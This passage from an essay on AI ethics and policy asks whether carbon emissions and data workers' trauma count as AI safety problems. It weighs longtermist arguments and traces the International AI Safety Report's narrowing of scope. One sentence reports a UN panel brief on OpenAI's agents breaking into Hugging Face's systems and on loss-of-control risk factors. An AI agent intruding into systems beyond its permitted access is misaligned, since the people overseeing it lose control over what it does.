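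Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for all the later ones, which comes to v ÷ r. So the cut is worth:

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth one century. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future saved is proportionally shorter.

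Bostrom's cut subtracts 10⁻⁸ from the probability itself, so in this model it is worth 10⁻⁸ × v ÷ r. With his billion lives a century and a risk of 20% per century, v ÷ r is 5 billion lives, and the cut is worth 50 lives instead of 100 million. With ten billion lives a century, it is worth 500. For the cut to be worth 100 million lives with Bostrom's population, v ÷ r must be 10¹⁶ lives, which requires a risk of about one in ten million per century. His figure therefore depends on humanity one day becoming extremely safe.

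Thorstad tests several assumptions that might restore Bostrom's large number. Suppose each century is more valuable than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f × v ÷ r, where v is the value of this century and r is the risk per century. At 20% risk, a 10% cut is worth only half as much as this century. If value doesn't grow, but the risk in every future century is cut by 10%, the benefit is worth five-ninths of a century.

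What does rescue it is a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by a steep fall. Applying this to Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut, with a billion lives a century, gives very different results depending on how long the dangerous period lasts:

| Risk of extinction per century | Value of Bostrom's cut, in lives |
|---|---|
| 20% forever | 50 |
| 0.1% forever | 10,000 |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 1 in 10 million | 80 million |
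| 20% for 10 centuries, then 1 in 10 million | 13 million |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 1 in 10 million | 1,800 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

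Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. One hope is that humanity will become wiser and more united. He points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting one of them with everyone else would multiply the number of people its government cares about by at most twenty, far less than the argument needs. Another hope comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that the model ties risk to consumption, while the main dangers come from new technology, and that it assumes societies spend their resources optimally.

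He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a big gap when the risk in question comes from AI, because the same technology might also make later centuries safe.

Thorstad's critics say his argument requires more confidence than anyone could have. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the large figure disappears only if it is nearly certain that risk will never fall close to zero. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to the two-century row in the table should still value Bostrom's cut at about 800,000 lives. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

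They are right about expected value. In Thorstad's algebra, the result depends on the chance of a long, safe future, but he doesn't show that this chance is negligible. Still, the less likely that future is, the more the argument relies on a small probability of a huge benefit.

### Tiny probabilities

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) imagines someone with $2,000 to give away. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of eventually allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which seems absurd to most people. Wilkinson gives the name "fanaticism" to the general principle that a chance, however tiny, of a good enough outcome is better than any certain benefit.

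Bostrom's calculation is surprisingly hard to reject. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with a probability another 0.1% lower, and keeps making offers on the same terms. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

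Someone who accepts every trade is reckless, while someone who stops partway is timid because they turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity also has strange consequences, such as that the best choice can depend on events in remote parts of the universe that nobody can affect.

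Wilkinson accepts fanaticism as the least bad option, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. That is a good reason to distrust those intuitions, but it doesn't show that fanaticism is correct.

A natural way to be timid is to hold that the future's value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that few people would swap a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion happy people for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If the limit is near the value of that utopia, Bostrom's 10⁵² lives add very little.

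How much this matters for AI safety depends on the size of the probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill note that nobody is a fanatic for wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They guess that a billion dollars of AI safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten times that. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation cuts it by only 1 in 10 billion, and they concede that the case for such a donation is less clear. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is also far below the risk on the bicycle ride. So a government or large foundation can fund AI safety without accepting fanaticism, provided the cut in risk is close to what Greaves and MacAskill guess.

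### Effects nobody can predict

Long-run effects may also be too hard to predict for their size to matter. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, investigates this using two models in which making a predictable difference gets harder the further ahead one looks. One reason he gives for this difficulty is that societies may be chaotic, so small errors in measuring the present would ruin any long-range forecast. Another is that it is hard to find anyone in history who successfully predicted events even centuries ahead.

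He finds that longtermism does well if people simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. On some plausible views of the world, though, most of its advantage comes from those probabilities, so the problem of fanaticism returns.

Preventing extinction is less exposed to this objection than most attempts to shape the future, because extinction is permanent. If humanity dies out this century, it will still be extinct in the year 5000, whatever else happens. It is harder to know whether a particular project makes extinction less likely. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval longtermists who, with the best intentions, might have backed spreading Christianity by force. But they argue that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems fair for the field as a whole, if not for every project.

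### Adding up small claims

Bostrom also assumes that many small benefits can together outweigh a large one. Philosophers including Scanlon, Frick and Voorhoeve have questioned this. On such a view, no number of mild headaches could justify letting someone die, because no single person with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as the dying person's.

This view favours helping data workers. Cutting extinction risk by 1 in 100 million improves each living person's chance of survival by the same amount. A worker with lasting psychological harm has a far stronger claim to help than any one of those people, and on this view it doesn't matter that there are billions of them.

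Greaves and MacAskill reply that this rules out too much. One Briton's decision to fight in the Second World War, or one person's decision to vote or to reduce their carbon footprint, makes almost no difference to any other individual. Yet in at least some of these cases the person clearly ought to act. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a note that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, so their reply is weaker against someone who wants to help particular workers.

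By Bressler's central estimate, emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide raises each person's chance of death by about 1 in 36 trillion, if the risk is spread evenly over 8.2 billion people. Anyone who refuses to add up small claims must therefore also give up much of the complaint about AI's emissions, and is left mainly with the complaint about data labour.

The objection is also weaker against the risk as a whole. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each living person faces a 1% chance of being killed by it and so has a strong claim to protection. These claims become tiny only when the effort to prevent the catastrophe is divided into small pieces.

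### Does the argument prove too much?

Bostrom's calculation applies to other harms as much as to those of producing AI. He wrote that one might consider even the tiniest cut in existential risk more valuable than saving a billion lives. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one in ten million already saves a billion lives in expectation. By that standard, money for malaria nets, vaccines and famine relief should go to reducing existential risk instead, for as long as it can reduce that risk at all.

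By Bostrom's calculation, much present AI safety work should lose its funding too. Stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, or detecting faked videos, prevents behaviour harms that are as bounded as the harms of producing AI. People who do this work may well be right that fixing today's failures teaches skills that will matter for more dangerous systems. But that defence relies on indirect effects, which someone could also claim for reducing production harms. For example, well-treated data workers might produce better data for safety training. Catastrophic stakes therefore can't justify excluding production harms from AI safety unless the field also excludes the other bounded harms it now covers.

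Longtermists can limit the argument's scope. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and choices, and concerns the value of extra resources at today's levels of spending. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether it would hold if the best long-term projects already received 10% of the world's income. These limits would stop longtermism from absorbing the whole economy, but the argument would still favor AI safety for a donor choosing today between that and bednets.

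In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) think the longtermist argument goes too far. It implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so democratic governments can't use it to set policy. But Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

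Bostrom reached a similar view in 2003 about people who care only for those who exist or will exist anyway. If extinction took about 40 years from each living person, it would be comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it would be very important but "not completely dominating". (He added that it could matter far more if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of settling space.)

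Greaves and MacAskill's figures show how much changes when future generations drop out. A cut in risk of 1 in 100,000 averts 82,000 deaths on average among the 8.2 billion people alive now:

| Use of $1 billion | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 250,000 | $4,000 |
| AI safety, if the risk is 0.1% | 82,000 | $12,000 |
| AI safety, if the risk is 1% | 820,000 | $1,200 |
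| Carbon cuts at $100 a tonne, 4.1 °C | 2,260 | $440,000 |

AI safety again beats carbon cuts, even at the lower risk, so the claim that it takes priority over cutting emissions can hold without longtermism. Whether it also beats bednets depends on the size of the risk. Both comparisons rely on the guess that a billion dollars removes 1% of the danger.

Cost-benefit analysis also lets governments fund more than one cause. A government willing to spend $1 million to avert a death (an illustrative figure) would fund everything in the table. It would rank AI safety above carbon cuts, but the carbon cuts would still be worth making.

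## Whether emitted carbon and workers' trauma can be undone

A table of costs per death averted doesn't show whether anyone could repair the damage later. Premise 5 was that people can undo production harms, for instance by removing carbon from the air or by treating and compensating workers, but can't undo an existential catastrophe. Whether this is true depends on what counts as undoing a harm.

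### Four meanings of "reversible"

Suppose a factory spills solvent into a river and a fisherman falls ill. People may be able to clean the river. The fisherman may or may not recover, but the factory can compensate him either way. Society carries on, with doctors and courts that can deal with the next spill. Someone who calls the spill reversible could mean physical restoration, the victim's recovery, compensation, or the recovery of civilisation.

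The case for leaving production harms out of AI safety requires only that civilisation can recover from them, because it contrasts them with an existential catastrophe. A spill falls far short of that, even if the river stays poisoned and the fisherman dies. But the examples in premise 5 use the other meanings. Carbon removal is physical restoration, therapy helps victims recover, and payment is compensation. These examples make the premise sound more reassuring than it is, because they suggest that the victims will be all right.

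Many of them won't be. On Bressler's figures, AI's emissions in 2025 alone will kill thousands of people, and nobody recovers from that.

### How long carbon dioxide lasts

Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, used a simplified climate model in which emissions grow by 2% a year and then suddenly stop. Carbon dioxide in the air then falls, quickly at first and then slowly as the gas mixes into the deep ocean. After a thousand years, about 20% of what people emitted is still in the air. At that rate, about 7.6 million tonnes of AI's estimated 38 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 would remain.

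The temperature hardly falls after emissions stop. Less carbon dioxide means less warming, but as the ocean warms, it also takes up less heat from the air. Both processes depend on how fast the deep ocean mixes, so they nearly cancel out, and the temperature stays within about half a degree of its starting level for the rest of the millennium.

Emitted carbon can also reduce rainfall for centuries. If carbon dioxide peaks at 450 to 600 parts per million, up from about 385 when the paper came out, southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia would lose roughly 8% to 16% of their dry-season rain. Rainfall in the American Dust Bowl dropped by about 10%, but only for a decade or two. AI would cause only a small part of the future losses.

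Later research mostly agrees about the temperature. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) compared 18 models and found that, averaged across the models, the world is 0.07 °C cooler 50 years after emissions stop than when they stopped. Individual models ranged from 0.36 °C cooler to 0.29 °C warmer.

None of this refutes premise 5, because Solomon and colleagues' definition of "irreversible" excludes technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. They show that the climate won't recover by itself within a thousand years, which leaves open whether people could restore it. Cutting emissions can also still limit warming, because further warming depends mostly on further emissions, even though past warming persists. RealClimate's *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unstoppable* (2009), a response by climate scientists, makes this distinction in its title.

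### What removal costs

Machines that filter carbon dioxide out of ordinary air have so far cost from several hundred dollars to more than $1,000 per tonne. In 2021 the US Department of Energy set a target of less than $100. The table shows what removal would cost at three prices, assuming that a gas plant emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and using Bressler's central estimate of deaths per tonne:

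| Price per tonne removed | All of AI's 2025 emissions | Each kilowatt-hour of gas power | Each death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $3.8 billion | 4 cents | $440,000 |
| $500 | $19 billion | 20 cents | $2.2 million |
| $1,000 | $38 billion | 40 cents | $4.4 million |

Removing a gas plant's carbon dioxide from the air at $500 a tonne would cost more than a data centre usually pays for the plant's electricity. The AI industry could probably afford the $19 billion needed to remove its emissions, but existing machines capture far less each year than AI emits. Planting trees is cheaper, but the carbon returns to the air if the trees burn.

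The argument for reversibility is stronger because the carbon does not have to be removed immediately. Most of the deaths in Bressler's model come in the second half of the century, so removing the carbon by 2050 would prevent most of them. Paying in advance would also be fairly cheap, since about $206 invested today at 3% above inflation grows to $500 in 30 years. If AI companies set aside that much for every tonne they emit, it would be reasonable to call most of the harm reversible.

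Without such a fund, the claim is only that somebody could remove the carbon. Some economic estimates similarly assume that a richer future world will cut emissions more efficiently. Solomon and colleagues criticise this assumption because it ignores how long the damage lasts. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) found that bringing temperatures back down would lead to less long-term sea-level rise than just stopping further warming, but that technical and economic limits on carbon removal mean nobody can be confident of lowering them in time.

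Building gas plants to power AI can also lead to decades of further emissions, because these plants commonly run for 30 years or more. A one-gigawatt plant built to supply a data centre and running at 80% of capacity would emit about 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Over 30 years that comes to 84 million tonnes, more than twice AI's estimated emissions in 2025. The owner could avoid some of these emissions by closing the plant early. But once the owner has paid for the plant, it is worth keeping open as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

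*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) goes further and describes some of AI's environmental impacts as "potentially irreversible". However, it mainly covers the effects of AI becoming part of farming, oil production and other industries, and less the resources AI uses directly. Many of those effects are behaviour harms, so they don't count against premise 5.

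### Trauma among Facebook's moderators in Kenya

Whether psychological injury can be undone depends mainly on whether the victims recover, since there is no physical state to restore as there is with a river or the air. Some of the clearest evidence comes from content moderators, who decide which posts a social network should remove. Their work is not quite data labour, because they clean up a website instead of preparing training data. But looking at violent material all day is similar work for either purpose, and Sama, the outsourcing firm that employed Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, also labelled data for AI.

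In December 2024, lawyers for 185 former moderators who are suing Facebook's owner, Meta, filed medical reports on 144 of them. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 81% of these had severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed them. He said the moderators had seen murders, suicides and the sexual abuse of children every day. One described nightmares, flashbacks and paranoia. Another came to fear dotted patterns after seeing a picture of maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand.

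Kanyanya said in an affidavit, quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, that many of the moderators were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

These moderators volunteered for assessment while suing for damages, so they were probably more ill than moderators in general, and some may have had reason to emphasise their symptoms. They had also lost their jobs, and the closure of the Nairobi operation left many workers without permits to keep working, which could cause a lot of distress by itself. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the lawsuit, but said its contracts set out expectations about counselling and training, and that moderators could blur graphic content or view it in black and white.

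Self-selection can't explain the whole result. The 81% is about 117 people. Even if none of the 41 claimants who skipped the assessment had severe PTSD, the rate among claimants would be 63%. Sama laid off 260 moderators in 2023, and 117 is about 45% of that number, even if nobody else had severe PTSD. The true rate could be lower, because the claimants worked there at various times between 2019 and 2023, and more than 260 moderators may have worked there over those years. These calculations also assume that the diagnoses are right, and an independent assessment would be much better evidence.

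It is harder to say whether the injuries are permanent. Foxglove, a British non-profit supporting the lawsuit, says moderating Facebook causes "lifelong PTSD" in almost everyone who does it. An examination after a year can't show that the condition is lifelong. Therapy helps many people with PTSD, but not all, and some of these moderators may recover fully while others may be ill for decades. So if undoing the harm means recovery, premise 5 is probably true of some workers and false of others.

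### Whether the moderators can get compensation

The claimants want 25.9 billion Kenyan shillings, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. That is roughly $200 million, or $1.1 million each. Muthoni describes a similar claim by 30 former moderators in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

The larger case began in March 2023. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias writes that Meta argued Kenyan courts had no power over it because it wasn't based in the country and didn't directly employ the moderators. A labour court disagreed and called Meta the moderators' "true employer", in part because they worked in Facebook's own software. In June 2023 the court also ordered Facebook to provide them with medical and psychiatric care.

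Mediation started that August and soon failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that the talks collapsed after the moderators rejected an offer as too low. Sama told reporters it had settled separately with about 60 moderators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the case to go to trial. The labour court was due to rule on 12 February 2026 but postponed the ruling without setting a new date, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). Meta then ended another large contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 layoffs, according to the American broadcaster WHIO. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling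 its assets.

The moderators may now depend on Meta for most of any compensation they receive. Later that month, The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for affected workers to be compensated. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports its complaint that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while another company benefits. The law could also become less favourable to workers. Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses working conditions, reported that Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour violations.

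Compensation is possible, but more than three years after the moderators sued, most of them apparently have received none. Even a large payment might not fully make up for the injury. One test is whether someone who knew what the job would do to them would have accepted it for the money. Some people might accept it for $1.1 million, but probably not for a few months' wages.

Engineers can remove a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air, but nobody can tell which deaths that tonne caused, and many of the victims are not yet born. The moderators, by contrast, are 185 identifiable people, and a court could order Meta to compensate them.

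### What extinction adds

A defender of the reversibility argument can reply that extinction is different because it leaves nobody to repair the harm. As long as civilisation survives, engineers can make carbon removal cheaper and psychiatrists can find better treatments for PTSD.

This is a good reason to give extinction extra weight. A disaster that kills 99% of people and leaves the rest able to rebuild is terrible, but one that kills everyone also ends any chance of rebuilding. Smaller losses can still be permanent, however. A death in a heatwave is as irreversible as a death in an extinction, and the survival of other people doesn't undo it. Premise 5 would be more accurate if it claimed only that civilisation can recover from production harms, which is very likely true, apart from the small chance that warming itself ends civilisation.

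In this form, the premise adds less to the case than it seems to, because the argument from catastrophic stakes already includes irreversibility. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake only because extinction is permanent, so treating irreversibility as another reason of the same kind would count those lives twice.

Reversibility can still affect timing. If people can repair one harm later but not another, it may make sense to prevent the permanent one first and come back to the other. How much harm waiting does depends on the damage in the meantime. For carbon, waiting does fairly little harm in the first few decades, because most of the deaths come late in the century, provided that someone eventually removes it. For trauma, the harm starts immediately. If a moderator develops PTSD at 25 and gets effective treatment at 45, the treatment can improve the rest of their life, but they have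 still lived with the illness for twenty years. Waiting is therefore easier to defend for carbon, even though it lasts a thousand years if nobody removes it, than for an injury that a doctor might be able to treat now.

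## The International AI Safety Report's decision to drop environmental impacts

Leaving a harm alone for now is easier to defend if somebody else is already working on it. Premise 8 was that environmental and labour movements already work on production harms. Governments have reasoned similarly about official bodies when deciding what AI safety should cover. The clearest case is the International AI Safety Report, which covered environmental impacts in 2025 but left them out in 2026, partly to complement a new United Nations panel. The panel has since published its first report, so readers can check whether it took over the subjects the safety report dropped.

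### The summit that set the scope

The report grew out of a summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's note on the summit's scope, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), starts by defining AI safety very broadly as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms can be deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological or economic, so a data worker's trauma could arguably count.

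The government limited the summit itself to misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It said it did not want to play down wider societal risks, such as misinformation, bias and mass automation, but it thought existing international processes and each country's own policies could deal with these best. The international processes it pointed to included work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Council of Europe.

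This was a sensible choice for a two-day meeting of about 100 people. But all three examples are behaviour harms. Neither the summit's subjects nor the examples left to others include environmental damage or data labour. The government may have assumed that someone would handle these too, but it didn't name anyone.

### What the 2025 edition covered

A group of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), with advisers nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its section on environmental risks (2.3.4) is about 11 pages long, one page longer than the section on loss of control.

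The experts called general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks, a "moderate but rapidly growing contributor" to global environmental impacts. They estimated that AI accounts for 0.06% to 0.17% of all greenhouse gas emissions, close to what more recent figures suggest.

They also explained why efficiency gains had not stopped the growth. Each year, the energy needed for each computation was falling by about 26%, but the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold. On those trends, the energy used for training almost triples every year (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3).

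One of their examples is Meta's estimate that training its Llama 3 models emitted 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At Bressler's rates, those emissions cause between one and three deaths by 2100. Meta said it had offset them by buying a matching amount of renewable energy. The experts warned that such purchases don't always reduce emissions, because it is hard to verify that the reductions wouldn't have happened anyway.

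Much of the section is about gaps in the evidence. Making the hardware can account for up to half of a model's emissions, but manufacturers publish little data, partly to protect trade secrets. Forecasts of US data centres' electricity use in 2030 ranged from 270 to 930 terawatt-hours.

Bengio and his co-authors gave data labour a single paragraph, in a section on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. They called it "ghost work", meaning hidden labour that supports the development of AI, often in precarious conditions. They wrote that it can provide opportunities in poorer countries, but that platforms move between markets to find cheaper workers, and that workers face erratic schedules, heavy workloads and graphic content that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. The section's key findings and policy discussion don't mention these workers. So even the broader edition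 treated their injuries mainly as a result of inequality between countries.

### The narrower 2026 edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the focus of the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

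The International AI Safety Report gave two reasons for narrowing its scope. The first was that uncertainty is high at the frontier, so careful analysis is especially valuable there. The second was that a narrower report would complement other assessments, such as that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he is well placed to coordinate the two. But the report's second edition relied on the panel before it had decided what to study. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025, when the panel had no members. The UN General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 but did not appoint its 40 experts until February 2026, the month the second edition came out, and they first met in March.

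The argument from uncertainty doesn't fully explain their choice of topics either. Bengio and colleagues write that some risks they kept, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust evidence. Meanwhile, the highest forecast for US data centres' electricity use was more than three times the lowest.

The risks that stayed include scams, cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, job losses and overreliance on chatbots. These are all behaviour harms, though the report dropped other behaviour harms, such as bias and many privacy violations. It also defined systemic risks as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI. The 2025 edition had listed environmental damage as a systemic risk, but much of the damage from making chips and training models happens before deployment.

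Data labour got less of an explanation. The footnote doesn't mention it, and the section that contained the paragraph on ghost work is missing from the new table of contents. Bengio and colleagues describe data labelling as a labour-intensive stage of building models that is sensitive to labour costs and to rules on cross-border contracts. This makes low pay relevant to the cost of building AI, but the description doesn't cover its effect on the workers.

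### What the UN panel took on

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, less than four months after its first meeting. Section 3.4 covers security, systems and the environment together, and one of its six key points is about environmental impacts. The panel writes that these impacts are growing significantly, lists energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, and notes that poorer countries suffer disproportionately. It also warns that rebound effects may cancel out gains in efficiency. This key point contains no figures, while a case study of AI's hacking abilities in the same section takes up more than a page.

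The panel returns to the environment when it discusses evidence gaps, noting the lack of standardised measurement and reporting across AI's life cycle. It also plans a separate brief on AI and the environment, which could restore much of what the safety report dropped. But its first brief examined how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced that brief in September. The choice is understandable after such a serious incident, but the safety report had kept loss of control as a subject.

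The preliminary report gives data labour even less attention than environmental impacts. A full-text search finds data annotation mentioned only once, in a list of stages in AI's supply chain whose impacts need further investigation. The panel describes high-quality human-labelled data as a growing bottleneck for developers, but the report doesn't cover annotators' pay, working conditions or trauma. One article in its references has "Labor Exploitation" in the title, but the panel cites it for AI's unequal effects on poorer countries. The panel discusses the mental health of chatbot users at length, including several deaths, but not the mental health of the people who label the chatbots' training data.

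| Document | Environmental impacts | Data labour |
|---|---|---|
| UK summit note, 2023 | Neither a subject nor an example of a risk left to others | Neither a subject nor an example of a risk left to others |
| Safety report, January 2025 | A section of about 11 pages | One paragraph, in a section on inequality between countries |
| Safety report, February 2026 | Dropped, with a footnote | No mention in the footnote; labelling described as a stage in building models |
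| UN panel, July 2026 | One key point, one evidence gap and a planned brief | One stage in a supply chain that needs more study |

Other parts of the UN have done more on the environment. In June 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on AI companies to disclose their environmental footprint, as Wright (2026) reports in *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint*. The UN also launched a reporting initiative, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026). If companies cooperate, their disclosures could fill some of the gaps that the 2025 safety report described. The UN University and the International Energy Agency already publish detailed estimates.

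Premise 8 holds up fairly well for research on AI's environmental impacts, though most of that research comes from bodies other than the panel. Research doesn't cut emissions by itself, and funding for cutting them is a separate matter. The premise is much weaker for data labour. Fairwork and others study working conditions, but the International AI Safety Report didn't refer readers to any of them when it dropped the subject, and the panel it did name has barely covered data labour.

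### From priority to exclusion

Suppose the priority claim is true. Someone might then argue:

1. Covering production harms in a safety report takes work that could go to catastrophic risk instead.
2. That work would do more good on catastrophic risk.
3. So a safety report should leave production harms out.
4. So production harms are not AI safety problems.

The first step is only partly true. The 2025 writing group included Emma Strubell, a computer scientist known for measuring the energy use of language models, and she isn't in the 2026 group. Without an environmental section, she might not have contributed at all, and she probably wouldn't have spent the same hours on loss of control. Readers' time is easier to redirect, but the environmental section took up only about 5% of the 2025 edition.

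The priority claim also can't explain why the 2026 edition still covers loneliness among users of companion chatbots and the weakening of critical thinking. These harms may be serious, but they are far from catastrophic, and it isn't obvious that another page on either would do more good than a page on emissions that may kill thousands of people a year.

The last step fails even if the others hold, because a field's boundary need not match its priorities, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out. The 2025 edition covered both loss of control and emissions. Bengio and colleagues wrote only that their scope was narrower, so their decision fits the specialisation claim without committing them to the exclusion claim. Still, a minister who reads a government-backed document called the *International AI Safety Report* may well take its contents as a guide to what AI safety is.

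One better argument for exclusion, which doesn't rely on the priority claim, is that these subjects require different expertise. People who test whether a model can write malware don't usually know much about groundwater or employment law, and their methods don't carry over, since questioning a model won't reveal how much its annotators earned. This is a good reason to have separate teams, but a weaker reason to leave a subject out of a report with over 100 contributors, which can recruit the specialists it needs.

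Another reason to leave production harms out of AI safety is clarity. If safety includes them, moving a model from a coal-powered data centre to a hydroelectric one makes it safer, although it will still give the same answers to someone planning an attack. A single safety rating that combined production harms with harms from use could give a dangerous model a good score because it runs on clean electricity. This is a problem for ratings and standards, but reporting the two kinds of harm separately would solve most of it.

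For environmental impacts, avoiding duplication is the most convincing of the three reasons. The International Energy Agency updates its figures regularly and has far more energy expertise than a group of AI researchers, so a safety report could cite its work in a paragraph and lose little. The argument mostly fails for data labour, because neither the safety report nor the panel covers the subject enough for the other to duplicate.

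Gaps like this can appear without anyone deciding that a harm is unimportant. The UK government had a short summit to run, the safety report was meant to focus on frontier AI, and the panel had only a few months to write about everything from farming to elections. Each choice was reasonable, but together they left data workers with less coverage in 2026 than the single paragraph they had in 2025. A simple precaution would be to name the body that now covers each subject a report drops, and to check before the next edition that it does. A good time for the panel to check will be its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

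A harm left out of AI safety also loses the authority of the word "safety". Governments have held summits and founded institutes under that name, and the public tends to expect safety rules to be compulsory, while companies often treat ethical principles as voluntary. A good report on data labour from a labour organisation might never reach the officials who read about AI safety. The counterargument is that the word has this authority partly because people associate it with serious and specific dangers, and it could lose some of it by covering every complaint about the industry. Experiments can test whether concern for one kind of harm reduces concern for another.

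### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for a broad definition

Two months before the Bletchley summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) argued in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* for a definition of AI safety that explicitly includes production harms. They wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI. They divided AI's harms into accidents, misuse, supply chain harms and structural harms such as concentrated economic power. Supply chain harms include poor labour practices, environmental impacts and the inappropriate use of personal data or intellectual property.

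They compare AI with medicines, air travel and food, where the idea of safety helps maintain public trust and protect things people value. These comparisons support their case less than they suggest. Food safety inspectors check whether food will make people ill, and usually leave farm workers' wages to other officials. Air safety rules limit pilots' working hours, but mainly because tired pilots are more likely to crash. By analogy, annotators' working conditions would be part of AI safety when they affect how a model behaves, but their trauma wouldn't count for its own sake.

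Davies and Birtwistle also warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude all existing AI systems from international governance. The safety report didn't become that narrow, and its 2026 edition still covers scams, sexual images made without consent and other harms that today's systems cause.

They add that a broad definition need not be zero-sum, because the same measures help with many risks. Their examples are testing before release, making companies in the supply chain more accountable, and involving the public in decisions. This is only partly true of production harms. Testing a finished model doesn't help the people who labelled its data, but accountability could help them a lot, particularly if it made AI developers responsible for conditions at their contractors.

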